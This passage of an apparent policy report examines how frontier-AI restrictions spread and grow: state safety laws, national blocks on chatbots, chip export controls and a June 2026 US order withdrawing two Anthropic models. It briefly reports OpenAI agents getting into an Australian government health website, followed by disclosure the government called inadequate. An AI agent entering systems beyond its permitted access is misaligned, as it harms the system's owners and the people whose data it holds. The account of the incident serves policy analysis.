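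New York has the same two tiers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists the transparency report among the duties of all frontier developers. But the act's main civil penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, apply only to large developers. A well-funded start-up with little revenue would therefore have duties in New York but little risk of a fine.

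Sources also disagree on dates and deadlines. CSIS says that SB 53 applies from January 2027, but Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, says January 2026. The confusion may come from the statute's requirement that state agencies begin their annual reports by January 2027. CSIS also says that Illinois has a 15-day deadline for reporting most incidents, like California, but the Illinois bill sets a 72-hour deadline, like New York's.

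### Did the frameworks evolve together?

CSIS compared nine frameworks. Six were state bills: SB 1047, SB 53, RAISE, SB 315 and the Massachusetts and Michigan bills. The others were the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the commitments that 20 companies signed around the Seoul summit in May 2024, and a transparency framework that Anthropic proposed to legislators. Four duties appear in all nine: the developer must adopt a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess its models for dangerous capabilities, and reduce the risks it finds.

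The frameworks agree much less on what they cover. The EU's rules reach smaller models, and its AI Office can add individual models below the threshold. A draft of SB 53 contained a weaker power, which was later removed. It would have let the attorney general propose adding smaller developers, but adding them would have required a new law. The EU's rules also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights, which no American bill in the comparison does.

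CSIS concludes that the frameworks evolved together, and that the EU did not export its model through a Brussels effect. Its evidence is mostly the overlap in who was involved. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired the group working on technical risk mitigation for the EU code. Rishi Bommasani co-wrote the California report and was a vice chair of the code's transparency group. Many of the same civil society organisations and the same handful of companies also took part on both sides of the Atlantic.

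This seems right about the EU and the United States. Biden's order came before the AI Act was final, and American states have not adopted the most distinctively European parts of the Act, its lower threshold and wider list of risks. Ideas could also plausibly have moved in both directions through the people involved on both sides, though this overlap cannot show what any of the governments would have done without it.

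The comparison is less useful for measuring how far convergence has gone. CSIS chose frameworks that regulate frontier models, and included Anthropic's because the company had written it to influence legislators, so the frameworks were bound to have some similarities. The sample also excludes governments that considered such rules but adopted none.

Shared evolution can include copying, and CSIS itself describes something close to copying among the states. It suggests that the final version of SB 53 had a "lock-in effect". Once there was a version that industry could accept, New York and Massachusetts moved quickly towards it.

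Leading developers had also largely accepted the shared duties already. According to SB 53's findings, the major companies had made safety frameworks an industry best practice before the law required them. States that copied the rule were asking those companies to continue an existing practice, and to do it truthfully. Because a ban would require them to give up a product, the quick spread of these laws is weak evidence of how quickly a ban would spread.

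### Blocks on ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok

Governments have blocked or suspended named AI products several times since 2023. These are restrictions in the strict sense, but they apply to the service people use and rarely to the underlying model.

| Product | Government | Measure and date | Ground | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Italy | Stop to processing of Italians' data, 30 March 2023 | Data protection | 28 April 2023 |
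| DeepSeek | Italy | Stop to processing of Italians' data, 30 January 2025 | Data protection | Open-ended |
| DeepSeek | Taiwan | Ban in government agencies, 31 January 2025 | Information security | Open-ended |
| DeepSeek | Australia | Ban on federal government devices, 4 February 2025 | Information security | Open-ended |
| DeepSeek | South Korea | Stop to new downloads, 15 February 2025 | Data protection | 28 April 2025 |
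| Grok | Indonesia | Block, 10 January 2026 | Sexual content | 1 February 2026, with conditions |
| Grok | Malaysia | Block, 11 January 2026 | Sexual content | 23 January 2026 |
| Grok | Philippines | Block, mid-January 2026 | Sexual content | Later in January 2026 |

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against ChatGPT under the GDPR. It objected that OpenAI told users too little about what it did with their data, had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI closed ChatGPT to people in Italy. It reopened the service four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to their data being used for training.

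Italy's suspension of ChatGPT is a good test of copying because the other EU countries apply the same regulation and had the same product on sale. Their authorities could have used Italy's reasoning almost unchanged, but none of them suspended ChatGPT. Spain's authority and Canada's privacy commissioner opened investigations, and the European authorities set up a joint task force. Ireland's commissioner, Helen Dixon, warned against rushing into prohibitions that would not hold up. Italy's order probably prompted some of this scrutiny, but the ban itself did not spread. OpenAI's quick concessions may have helped prevent a second ban, since they removed part of the reason for one within a month.

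The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and its free app topped the download charts a week later. Italy, Taiwan and Australia restricted DeepSeek within about a fortnight of the release. Texas banned the app from state devices on 31 January and New York on 10 February, and the Czech government banned it from public administration in July. Many others did not block it, including the Irish and French data protection authorities, which sent DeepSeek questions.

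The speed of the restrictions alone suggests that governments were reacting to the same event rather than copying each other. They all saw the app's sudden popularity at once, and many had the same worry about data stored in China. They also acted on different legal grounds. Italy and South Korea relied on data protection law, while Taiwan, Australia and the American states relied on their authority over their own employees' equipment.

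The device bans look copied from an older rule. Taiwan, Australia and Texas had already banned TikTok, another Chinese-owned app, from government devices, so they could ban DeepSeek the same way with little new drafting. Such a ban is easy to adopt because it binds only the government that makes it. Private users could still use the app, and companies could download R1's weights for free and run the model on their own servers without sending anything to China. The governments were mostly restricting a Chinese data service and had no particular capability threshold in mind.

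**Grok.** Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, to make sexualised images of real women and of children. Indonesia blocked it on 10 January, Malaysia a day later, and the Philippines within the week. All three relied on existing law about illegal online content and restored access within about three weeks, after X promised safeguards.

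Malaysia's regulator was already reacting to the images before Indonesia acted, and had sent X formal notices on 3 and 8 January, so the order of the two countries' blocks doesn't show that Malaysia copied Indonesia. Indonesia's decision may still have made it easier for Malaysia to move from a notice to a block. Imitation is somewhat more plausible in the Philippines, which acted several days later, when both neighbours had a block in place. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January and the European Commission opened one on 26 January, but neither blocked Grok.

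In all three episodes, more governments investigated the product or limited their own use of it than blocked it for the public. The public blocks were short where the company made changes. Copying may have affected when some governments acted, but most of the blocks came close together because governments were reacting to the same event. Unlike the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, none of these measures was based on fear that people could use a frontier model to do harm, so they are weak evidence of whether governments would copy that kind of restriction.

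### New proposals in Australia and California

Australia announced on 10 November 2026 that it would legislate safety and security duties for frontier AI companies. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Piper Alderman, lists six duties. Companies would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation of their models, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks, and respond to updated standards. A new regulator would enforce the duties with "significant penalties".

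On the same day, the government released the recommendations of a review into an intrusion by OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). The agents had got into an Australian government health website, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government called the incident unacceptable and OpenAI's disclosure of it inadequate. It accepted all 18 recommendations, including one to consider mandatory reporting, with deadlines, of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents involving agents.

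A domestic incident therefore explains much of the timing, but not the whole list of duties. Published safety frameworks, risk management and incident reports are standard in American and European rules, and the plan's demand for independent evaluation makes it closer to Illinois's rules than to California's. Piper Alderman traces each of the six duties to a letter that a parliamentary committee sent the prime minister on 12 October. If the committee's full report cites foreign laws, that would be better evidence of copying than the similarity between the rules.

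Australia has not yet said which companies its plan would cover. It describes frontier AI as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability", which sets no numerical threshold, and the government could still use compute, capability, revenue or something else as the criterion. It also hasn't said whether a company that refuses an evaluation would pay a fine or lose the right to operate. The plan would be a restriction if it could exclude such a company from the market, but if the only penalty is a fine, it is mostly another set of disclosure and safety duties.

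California's government went further six days later. On 16 November, the state's Government Operations Agency proposed letting officials halt a model immediately, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Anadolu Agency. Officials could do this if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. The developer could then challenge the order in court and ask for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and withdraw the order once the danger had passed. The proposal is not binding, and the legislature would have to pass it.

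This power is stronger than the one in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their own models, whereas officials could now order them to do it. The power is also stronger than the version Anthropic had proposed to Newsom a month earlier, which would have required the government to go to court before blocking a release. CSIS had concluded in an analysis covering events up to June 2026 that the kill switch had lost support, but five months later California's administration had revived a form of it.

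Tam notes that several bipartisan proposals in Congress also include ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems. The resemblance could come from copying, shared advisers or alarm at the same incidents, and researchers cannot yet compare enacted texts because none of these proposals has become law. The other main part of California's proposal, under which licensed private organisations would test models against state standards, has a clearer history. CSIS reports that Virginia and Connecticut had recently enacted versions of this arrangement, known as independent verification organisations.

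### Federal attempts to stop the states

Congress can override state laws on a subject and forbid new ones, which lawyers call preemption. Researchers who study policy diffusion call this coercion. In Shipan and Volden's smoking study, it was associated with far fewer new local rules. A federal ban on state AI laws would stop states from copying each other's rules even if they wanted to.

Congress made its first serious attempt to block state AI laws in 2025, when it considered a ten-year moratorium as part of Trump's main spending bill and then dropped it. California published its frontier AI report during that debate. The report, as quoted in Government Technology, expressed hope that the state could offer a "blueprint for well-balanced policies beyond its borders". Supporters of a moratorium wanted to prevent that kind of influence.

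The administration then told agencies, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, to consider a state's AI rules when awarding funding. In December, an executive order created a task force to challenge state laws in court. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so these measures depend on lawsuits and the threat of lost funding. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override state laws.

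None of this stopped the copying. Hochul signed RAISE in the same month as Trump's order, and Pritzker signed the Illinois act seven months later. The threat may have influenced what the laws contained, because it gave states a reason to keep them modest and similar, but industry pressure pushed the same way and the two are hard to separate.

The states also prepared for a federal law. California and New York may accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting in place of their own. The Illinois bill would allow a federal rule to substitute for the whole act, but only if that rule requires independent audits at least as strict as those in Illinois.

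In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of a Great American AI Act, which would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. CSIS finds that its chapter on frontier models uses the same core duties as the state laws and adds independent verification organisations. The draft would thus copy the states' core duties into federal law while halting copying between states. Local smoking rules sometimes led to a state law in a similar way.

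According to Tam, no federal proposal for frontier AI, including this draft, had become law by late November 2026. The New York and Illinois acts are due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and California's legislature can still take up the emergency power.

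## How a limited restriction grows, and when it shrinks

A restriction can spread even if no other government copies it, because the government that made it may widen it. A voter who expects this might like the idea of a ban on models that can carry out cyberattacks but still vote against it, for fear that it will lead to a ban on all large models.

This slippery-slope argument is a claim about cause and effect, and it depends on the difference between two probabilities:

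P(end | first step) − P(end | no first step)

The risk that a first step adds is the chance of the feared outcome if the government takes the step, minus the chance if it doesn't. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a broad ban will follow a narrow one, and a 25 per cent chance that a broad ban will come without it, perhaps after an accident. The narrow ban adds five percentage points to the risk. If a voter thinks a broad ban would do ten times as much harm as the narrow ban does good, the expected harm from the added risk is 0.05 × 10, or half the benefit, and the voter should still support the narrow ban. A voter who forgot to subtract the 25 per cent would estimate the harm at three times the benefit and oppose it.

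The law professor Eugene Volokh defines a slippery slope in much the same way in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). He stresses that later voters, legislators and judges will decide whether to take the later step, even though a voter who supports the first step may know exactly where to stop.

### How a first step makes the next one likelier

A first step can make the next one easier. Volokh's main example is gun registration. A government that doesn't know who owns guns would have to search every home to confiscate them, but once owners have registered, it has a list of addresses. The register may also give the police grounds for search warrants they could not have obtained before. Volokh lists six ways registration might lead to confiscation and finds only these two fairly plausible. Neither requires anyone to change their mind about guns. A register of frontier models could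 have a similar effect, since a government can stop training more easily if it knows who is doing it and on which computers.

Suppose, for example, that 30 per cent of voters would support a broad ban on frontier models under any conditions, 25 per cent would support one only if a testing agency already existed, and 45 per cent would never support one. Without a testing agency, a broad ban would get 30 per cent of the vote and fail.

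Someone then proposes a narrow rule that bans only models capable of serious cyberattacks and creates an agency to test for this. The 30 per cent who want a broad ban vote for the narrow rule because it is the best on offer. The 25 per cent who don't want to pay for an agency vote against it. Of the 45 per cent who would never accept a broad ban, suppose that 25 points vote for the narrow rule on its merits. It passes with 55 per cent. Once the agency exists, the voters who objected to paying for it support a broad ban, which also passes with 55 per cent. The voters who wanted only the narrow rule have helped to bring about the broad ban, the result they liked least.

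The result depends on these numbers. If only 15 per cent of voters were waiting for an agency, and the other ten points never wanted a broad ban, support for the ban would stop at 45 per cent. The narrow rule also matters less if the agency would have existed anyway. If there were a 40 per cent chance that another law would have created it, the narrow rule would raise the chance of a broad ban by 60 percentage points instead of 100.

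Volokh calls a related mechanism "enforcement need". Some people mildly dislike a rule but dislike seeing it flouted even more, so once it exists they would rather enforce it harshly than leave it weak. He admits he overlooked this when he wrote an article in favour of cameras that photograph drivers at red lights. Readers pointed out that drivers could hide behind hats and sunglasses, which would create pressure to fine the car's owner regardless of who was driving. Similarly, if a government barred foreigners from using a model and they borrowed other people's accounts, it might then require identity checks on every customer.

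A restriction can also change attitudes, because people treat a law as evidence about the thing it restricts. Someone who knows nothing about the drug peyote may reasonably infer that it is dangerous because it is banned, since Congress presumably asked experts. A ban on one AI model could persuade voters that similar models are dangerous too. This inference is only as reliable as the government's information, and voters may not know how reliable that was.

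People also tolerate small changes because they have little time for politics and don't want to seem petty. A regulator that banned one more AI ability each year might never face the opposition it would face if it banned ten at once.

A rule can shift political power by changing who is left to oppose the next one. Burdensome gun registration might discourage people from buying guns, leaving fewer gun owners to vote against confiscation. Expensive licences for AI models might drive out small developers, leaving large companies that can afford the licences and don't mind a barrier to new competitors.

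Political momentum depends on who people believe is winning. If Congress passed a narrow ban after years of failed bills, campaigners for a broader one would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit sponsors. Volokh suggests that legislators can reduce this effect by passing the first step as part of a compromise, so that neither side looks like the clear winner.

Finally, courts can extend a rule. A judge who has upheld an order against a model that writes working attack code may next face a case about a model that only finds security flaws, and then one about a model that only explains them, with each case close to the last. Courts can also change a law into one that no legislature chose. In Volokh's example, a legislature legalises marijuana but keeps a ban on advertising it, and a court then strikes down the advertising ban because the product is now legal.

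Volokh wrote mainly about voters, legislators and judges, and says he did not look closely at executive or administrative decisions. Most AI restrictions so far have come from agencies. An agency that can widen a rule on its own authority depends less on momentum or a change in public mood, so lower costs and the need for enforcement probably matter more for agencies.

### Whether a vague boundary is necessary

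Frederick Schauer argued in his 1985 article *Slippery Slopes* that a slippery-slope claim requires either imprecise language or limited understanding. He wrote that the fear arises because someone other than the person who formulated a principle may have to apply it. On this view, a government can make a restriction much less likely to spread by defining its limits clearly and explaining them well.

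Rizzo and Whitman, in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* (2003), describe a slippery slope as a series of arguments in which people justify decisions with rules and rules with theories. Suppose an official blocks one model because it wrote attack code. The next official justifies that decision with a rule that governments should block models that help attackers, and a third justifies the rule with a theory that any software capable of serious harm should need state approval. That theory would also cover ordinary security tools, which the first official never intended to restrict. Rizzo and Whitman claim that accepting one argument makes people more likely to accept the next, but they expressly deny that it makes the next inevitable.

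Vague categories make such arguments easier. The oldest example is the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. Similarly, if a rule covers "dangerous" models, someone can always find a slightly less capable model that seems to deserve the same treatment, and then another.

Volokh disagrees with Schauer that a restriction needs imprecision or misunderstanding to grow. In the voting example, everyone can tell the narrow ban from the broad one, and the broad one passes anyway because the agency has made it cheaper. If he is right, a sharper definition may stop a court from stretching a rule without stopping a legislature from knowingly replacing it with a broader one. Experiments on how people redraw category boundaries are relevant to the imprecision and misunderstanding that Schauer had in mind, but not to the costs.

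### Why many slopes stop

Governments often take a first step without reaching the feared end. Volokh himself points out that societies accept police forces even though some have served police states. There is also a theoretical reason to expect a slide to stop. Suppose 30 per cent of voters want no rule, 40 per cent want a narrow one and 30 per cent want a broad one, and the voters at each extreme prefer the narrow rule to the opposite extreme. The moderates can join the voters who want a broad rule to pass the narrow one, then join those who want no rule to block the broad one. A slide requires some voters who rank the middle position last, such as those in the invented case who would pay for a broad ban but not for an agency that does little.

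A long chain of steps is also unlikely to be completed. If a slope has five steps, and each has a 70 per cent chance of following the one before, the chance of reaching the end is 0.7^5, or about 17 per cent. The chance can be low even if each step is more likely than the last. If the chances rose from 50 to 90 per cent in equal stages, the product would be about 15 per cent. This objection is weak against short slopes, though, and the invented case needs only two votes.

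The argument also applies to deregulation. Schauer discussed slopes that are slippery in both directions, and Volokh notes that a newly legal marijuana industry might quickly become rich enough to fight any return to prohibition. A government that allows one type of AI chip to be sold abroad may likewise strengthen a company that will lobby for permission to sell the next. Refusing a first step can also lead to the outcome its opponents fear. If legislators reject a narrow AI rule and a model then causes a disaster, they may hastily pass a much broader one. The difference between the two probabilities would then be negative, and an opponent of broad restrictions would have a reason to support the narrow one.

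The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog, goes further and argues that when one policy follows another, the usual reason is that the same motives produced both. It also argues that there is no slippery slope if the slope would run equally in both directions. The first point is a good one, and the same problem arises when common shocks make one government seem to copy another. The second doesn't follow, because two policies could each make the other more likely, whichever came first.

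Volokh wanted to include case studies but found it too hard to show that a first decision had caused a second. His closest example is an anecdote from Princeton, New Jersey, which he repeats in *Slippery Slope Arguments*, part of a serialisation of his article on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy. In 1993 an official of the town's health commission said there was no "slippery slope" from its rules on cigarette machines to a total ban on smoking in public places. The commission later banned smoking in all public places, including restaurants and taverns. But many American cities were restricting smoking in those years, so Princeton might well have adopted the ban without the earlier rules.

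### American chip controls from 2022 to 2026

American export controls on AI chips are a better test, because one agency, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, has changed them repeatedly and published its reasons. They are still indirect evidence, because they mostly restrict hardware, and only one of the rules in the main series covered AI models themselves.

| Date | Change | Direction | Likeliest explanation |
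|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips sold to China | First step | |
| October 2023 | Weaker chips and more countries | Wider | Enforcement need |
| October 2024 | Easier exports to approved data centres | Narrower | Lower costs for trusted buyers |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, with worldwide licensing and a control on model weights | Wider | Lower cost of the next step, enforcement need |
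| May 2025 | Diffusion Rule abandoned | Narrower | Change of government |
| September 2025 | Companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones | Wider | Enforcement need |
| November 2025 | September rule suspended for a year | Narrower | Trade negotiations |
| January 2026 | Some chip sales to China considered case by case | Narrower | Presidential decision |
| July 2026 | Licence-free chips for approved buyers in the United Arab Emirates | Narrower | Diplomacy |
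| November 2026 | Remote access and five more countries | Wider | Enforcement need, outside shock |

The 2022 rule used the speed of a chip's connections to other chips as one of its criteria, so a manufacturer could escape the rule by slowing the connections. A year later, in the rule's first extension, the bureau replaced that criterion with performance density, which relates a chip's computing power to its size. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), this change brought in less capable chips, and the bureau extended the licence requirements to 43 countries to stop China from buying through intermediaries. The bureau said it had to "close loopholes" to keep the controls effective.

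This fits Volokh's enforcement mechanism well, and it counts against the idea that only vague rules grow. Because the 2022 threshold was an exact number, manufacturers knew what they had to do to stay outside the controls. The bureau responded by changing the threshold. It tightened the controls again in December 2024 with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), which concerned goods made abroad with American technology. In January 2025 it added checks on chip factories' customers.

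At least one change in those years loosened the restrictions. The bureau's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) made it easier for approved data centres in certain countries to receive advanced chips.

The largest extension was the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which the bureau published in January 2025, five days before Donald Trump returned to office. It set up worldwide licensing for chips, with tiers of countries and exceptions for allies and small orders. It also added a control on the weights of certain advanced models, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The control covered only closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private.

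The bureau may have extended its controls from chips to weights because this took less work than building a new system. It already had licensing staff, lists of risky countries and several years' experience of controlling AI hardware. Its officials may also have worried that a company could train a model on permitted chips and then send the finished weights to a buyer who was not allowed the chips. But the same security fears could have produced a control on weights even without the chip rules, so the order of events doesn't show whether one led to the other.

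The new control never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the government told enforcement officials not to apply the Diffusion Rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates*. The government objected that the rule would burden American companies and offend dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, had already called the rule "unprecedented and misguided", as quoted in Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025).

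The election is the most obvious cause of the withdrawal, which none of Volokh's mechanisms for growth explains. One administration had written the rule without a vote in Congress, so the next could drop it the same way. The rule was also so new that few people depended on it. The older chip controls stayed in place after the change of government, although companies disliked those too.

A government can offer to lift a restriction that other countries dislike in exchange for concessions. In September 2025 the bureau extended licence requirements to any company at least 50 per cent owned by companies on its blacklists, again describing the change as closing a loophole. The extension lasted about six weeks. K&L Gates' *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) reports that the Treasury Secretary announced the suspension as part of trade negotiations with China.

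In January 2026 the bureau began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip and similar products to China case by case. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) cap shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to customers in the United States. Buyers must also screen their users to prevent unauthorised remote access. In July the United States allowed the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies there to receive advanced chips without licences.

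Opponents of the chip controls gained political power while the controls were in force, whereas in Volokh's gun example a restriction weakens the people who would oppose the next one. Nvidia became far richer during this period, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, personally lobbied Trump to loosen the controls, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). The lobbying may have contributed to the January decision, though that is hard to establish.

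Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips could still rent them remotely in other countries' data centres. The bureau had itself advised that providing computing power as a service was not an export. A rule it published on 19 November 2026 largely ended this access. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries on a restricted list. The limit equals the maximum computing power of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

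The rule can also cover chips that are already installed. If a foreign data centre starts to serve Chinese companies above the limit, its operator needs a licence (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The rule also applies when someone else uses the computing power to train or supply models for such companies (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). Separately, it requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is American-owned and the supplier files monthly reports.

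This is the clearest case of a first step that led to a later one. The bureau said it wanted to stop companies from getting around the existing controls, and in the rule's text it called the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". If the United States had never restricted chip sales to China, it would have had little reason to restrict chip rentals, so the chance of this rule without the earlier ones was probably close to zero.

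But the earlier controls don't explain the timing. NPR reports that the administration had resisted new limits on foreign access until a scandal at Nvidia. Huang had resigned days before, amid scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. The Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) notes that the House had already passed a bill to control remote access, so the idea had wide support before the scandal. Officials wanted to close a gap in the old rules, and the scandal probably made it harder to leave open.

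The bureau acted without waiting for that bill to become law. It had argued for the bill, which suggests that it thought it needed new powers, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A court may have to decide whether the existing statute is enough. If a court agrees with the bureau, future officials will have firmer authority to control computing services, and court rulings will be another way that restrictions grow.

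The same rule that expanded the hardware controls also formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule. According to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026), this removed the country tiers, the controls on model weights and the scheme for approved data centres. The model controls had gone unused, but by then the Commerce Department had already restricted two of Anthropic's models by letter, which suggests that deleting a written control does not stop officials from restricting models by other means.

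Across the series, most extensions protected an existing control against evasion, and most reductions came from elections, diplomacy or trade. Further growth is therefore likely wherever companies can get round a rule, but it can be reversed. The control on weights, for example, had stopped widening by May 2025.

### Expiry dates, exit conditions and published reasons

Officials who want a restriction to stay limited can publish specific reasons for it, which make it harder to read as a precedent for restricting other models. A broad reason can have the opposite effect, because it can justify restrictions beyond the rule's original threshold. For example, the chip rules of October 2023 required companies to notify the government about some chips below the new threshold, and Mondaq reports that chips which "contravene the original intention of the rule" could face future restrictions.

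An exit condition states what would end a restriction. A government might promise to release a model once independent testers can no longer defeat its safeguards, or once other companies openly offer the same ability. The January 2026 chip rule shows that officials can write fairly concrete conditions, since it limited volume and required independent testing in the United States. But those conditions applied to individual licences, and meeting them did not end the control. Exit conditions are weak if the agency that imposed the restriction decides alone whether anyone has met them.

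Legislators can also write a limit on the next step into the first law. Volokh suggests that a law allowing red-light cameras could expressly forbid fining a car's owner for someone else's driving. A later legislature could repeal the limit, but would have to do so openly. In the invented case, the narrow law could give the testing agency money and staff only for tests of cyberattack ability, so a broad ban would still be expensive. The November 2026 rule instead makes the next step easier. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) reports that the Secretary of Commerce may add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

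A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. Supporters then need enough votes to keep the law, instead of opponents needing enough to repeal it. Volokh assumes in his examples that changing the law takes about 55 per cent support, because legislative procedure favours the status quo. Suppose a broad ban passes with 55 per cent support, which then falls to 50 per cent. Its opponents also have only 50 per cent, so they can't repeal it. But if the ban has a sunset clause, it lapses because its supporters can't renew it.

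Sunset clauses have a mixed record. The American assault weapons ban of 1994 had a ten-year limit. Volokh quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who wanted to ban guns altogether and defended the 1994 ban as a way to prepare the public for confiscation. Congress let the ban lapse in 2004. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 put expiry dates on many of its new surveillance powers, but Congress made most of those powers permanent in 2006. Two cases can't show how often sunset clauses work. The assault weapons ban may also have lapsed because support for it was weak from the start, and weak support is a common reason for adding an expiry date in the first place. Comparing similar restrictions passed with and without expiry dates would give better evidence.

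A prominent time limit in the chip controls applied to relief from a restriction. Lowenstein Sandler's *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities* (2025) explains that the suspended ownership rule was due to return automatically on 10 November 2026. Under a sunset clause, the restriction would instead end unless officials renewed it. A sunset clause is probably weaker in an agency's rule than in a statute, because the agency can renew the rule without a vote by legislators.

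## The June 2026 export order on two Anthropic models

The Commerce Department took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market by sending a letter to one company, without writing a rule. This is the only known case of a government shutting off a frontier model because of what people might do with it, so it is the best test so far of whether one such restriction leads to another.

### From release to withdrawal

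Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to the public with heavy safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block apparent requests for help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use it, through a defensive cybersecurity programme called Project Glasswing.

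The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a note by the law firm Spencer Fane, says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic shut both models down for all customers and left its other models running.

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department three days later, and on 26 June Lutnick let some organisations use Mythos 5 again. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), dropped the licence requirement for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes the listed organisations as major American firms and government agencies.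 Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards, probably because the department could name everyone who would have it.

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier. The company says the classifier blocks over 99 per cent of attempts to use the technique that had alarmed officials, but also interrupts harmless coding work more often than before. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing power to help test them.

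### Foreign persons and deemed exports

An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog identifies the June document as an "is informed" letter. Under Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security can inform a company that it needs a licence for exports the published rules would otherwise allow. The requirement binds only the company that receives the letter. There is no draft or public comment period, and in this case the public could not read the text until Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

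*U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, an article on the cybersecurity news site HEAL Security, names two legal provisions behind the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies. The other is section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which officials normally use to keep American technology away from foreign military-intelligence agencies.

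In the export rules, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is not an American citizen, a permanent resident, a refugee or someone granted asylum. A French engineer with a green card is therefore not a foreign person, although Anthropic and much of the press used the looser phrase "foreign national". The term "foreign person" also covers companies organised outside the United States.

If an American company shows controlled technology to a Brazilian employee in Seattle, the rules treat this as an export to Brazil, called a deemed export. A deemed re-export happens abroad, as when a London office shows the technology to a colleague from a third country. Lutnick's letter covered both. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report, quotes the letter as applying to any foreign person "wherever located".

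These rules work well enough for blueprints and source code, which someone can take away and use. A person who types a question into Fable 5 gets only text back, and the model's weights stay on the provider's servers. It is unclear whether the provider has exported anything. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) asks whether the export would be the weights, the act of running the model, or the capability. The bureau's earlier advice on rented computing power suggested that this would not be an export. Anthropic complied with the letter, and the department withdrew it before any court ruled on the question.

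### Why a rule about foreigners removed the models for everyone

The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, since email addresses and payment cards don't establish it. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners in the United States, such as a foreign student in Boston. Anthropic could not have accepted even a few mistakes, since each one might have been an unlicensed export. The company said that hundreds of millions of people had access to the model. If it had 200 million users and half were foreign, a check that caught 99 per cent of the foreign users would still have missed a million.

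Lutnick's exception for Mythos 5 avoided this problem by exempting whole organisations, including their foreign staff, so nobody had to check users' nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises other developers to consider whether they need controls based on nationality. A developer with such controls could have kept an American service running.

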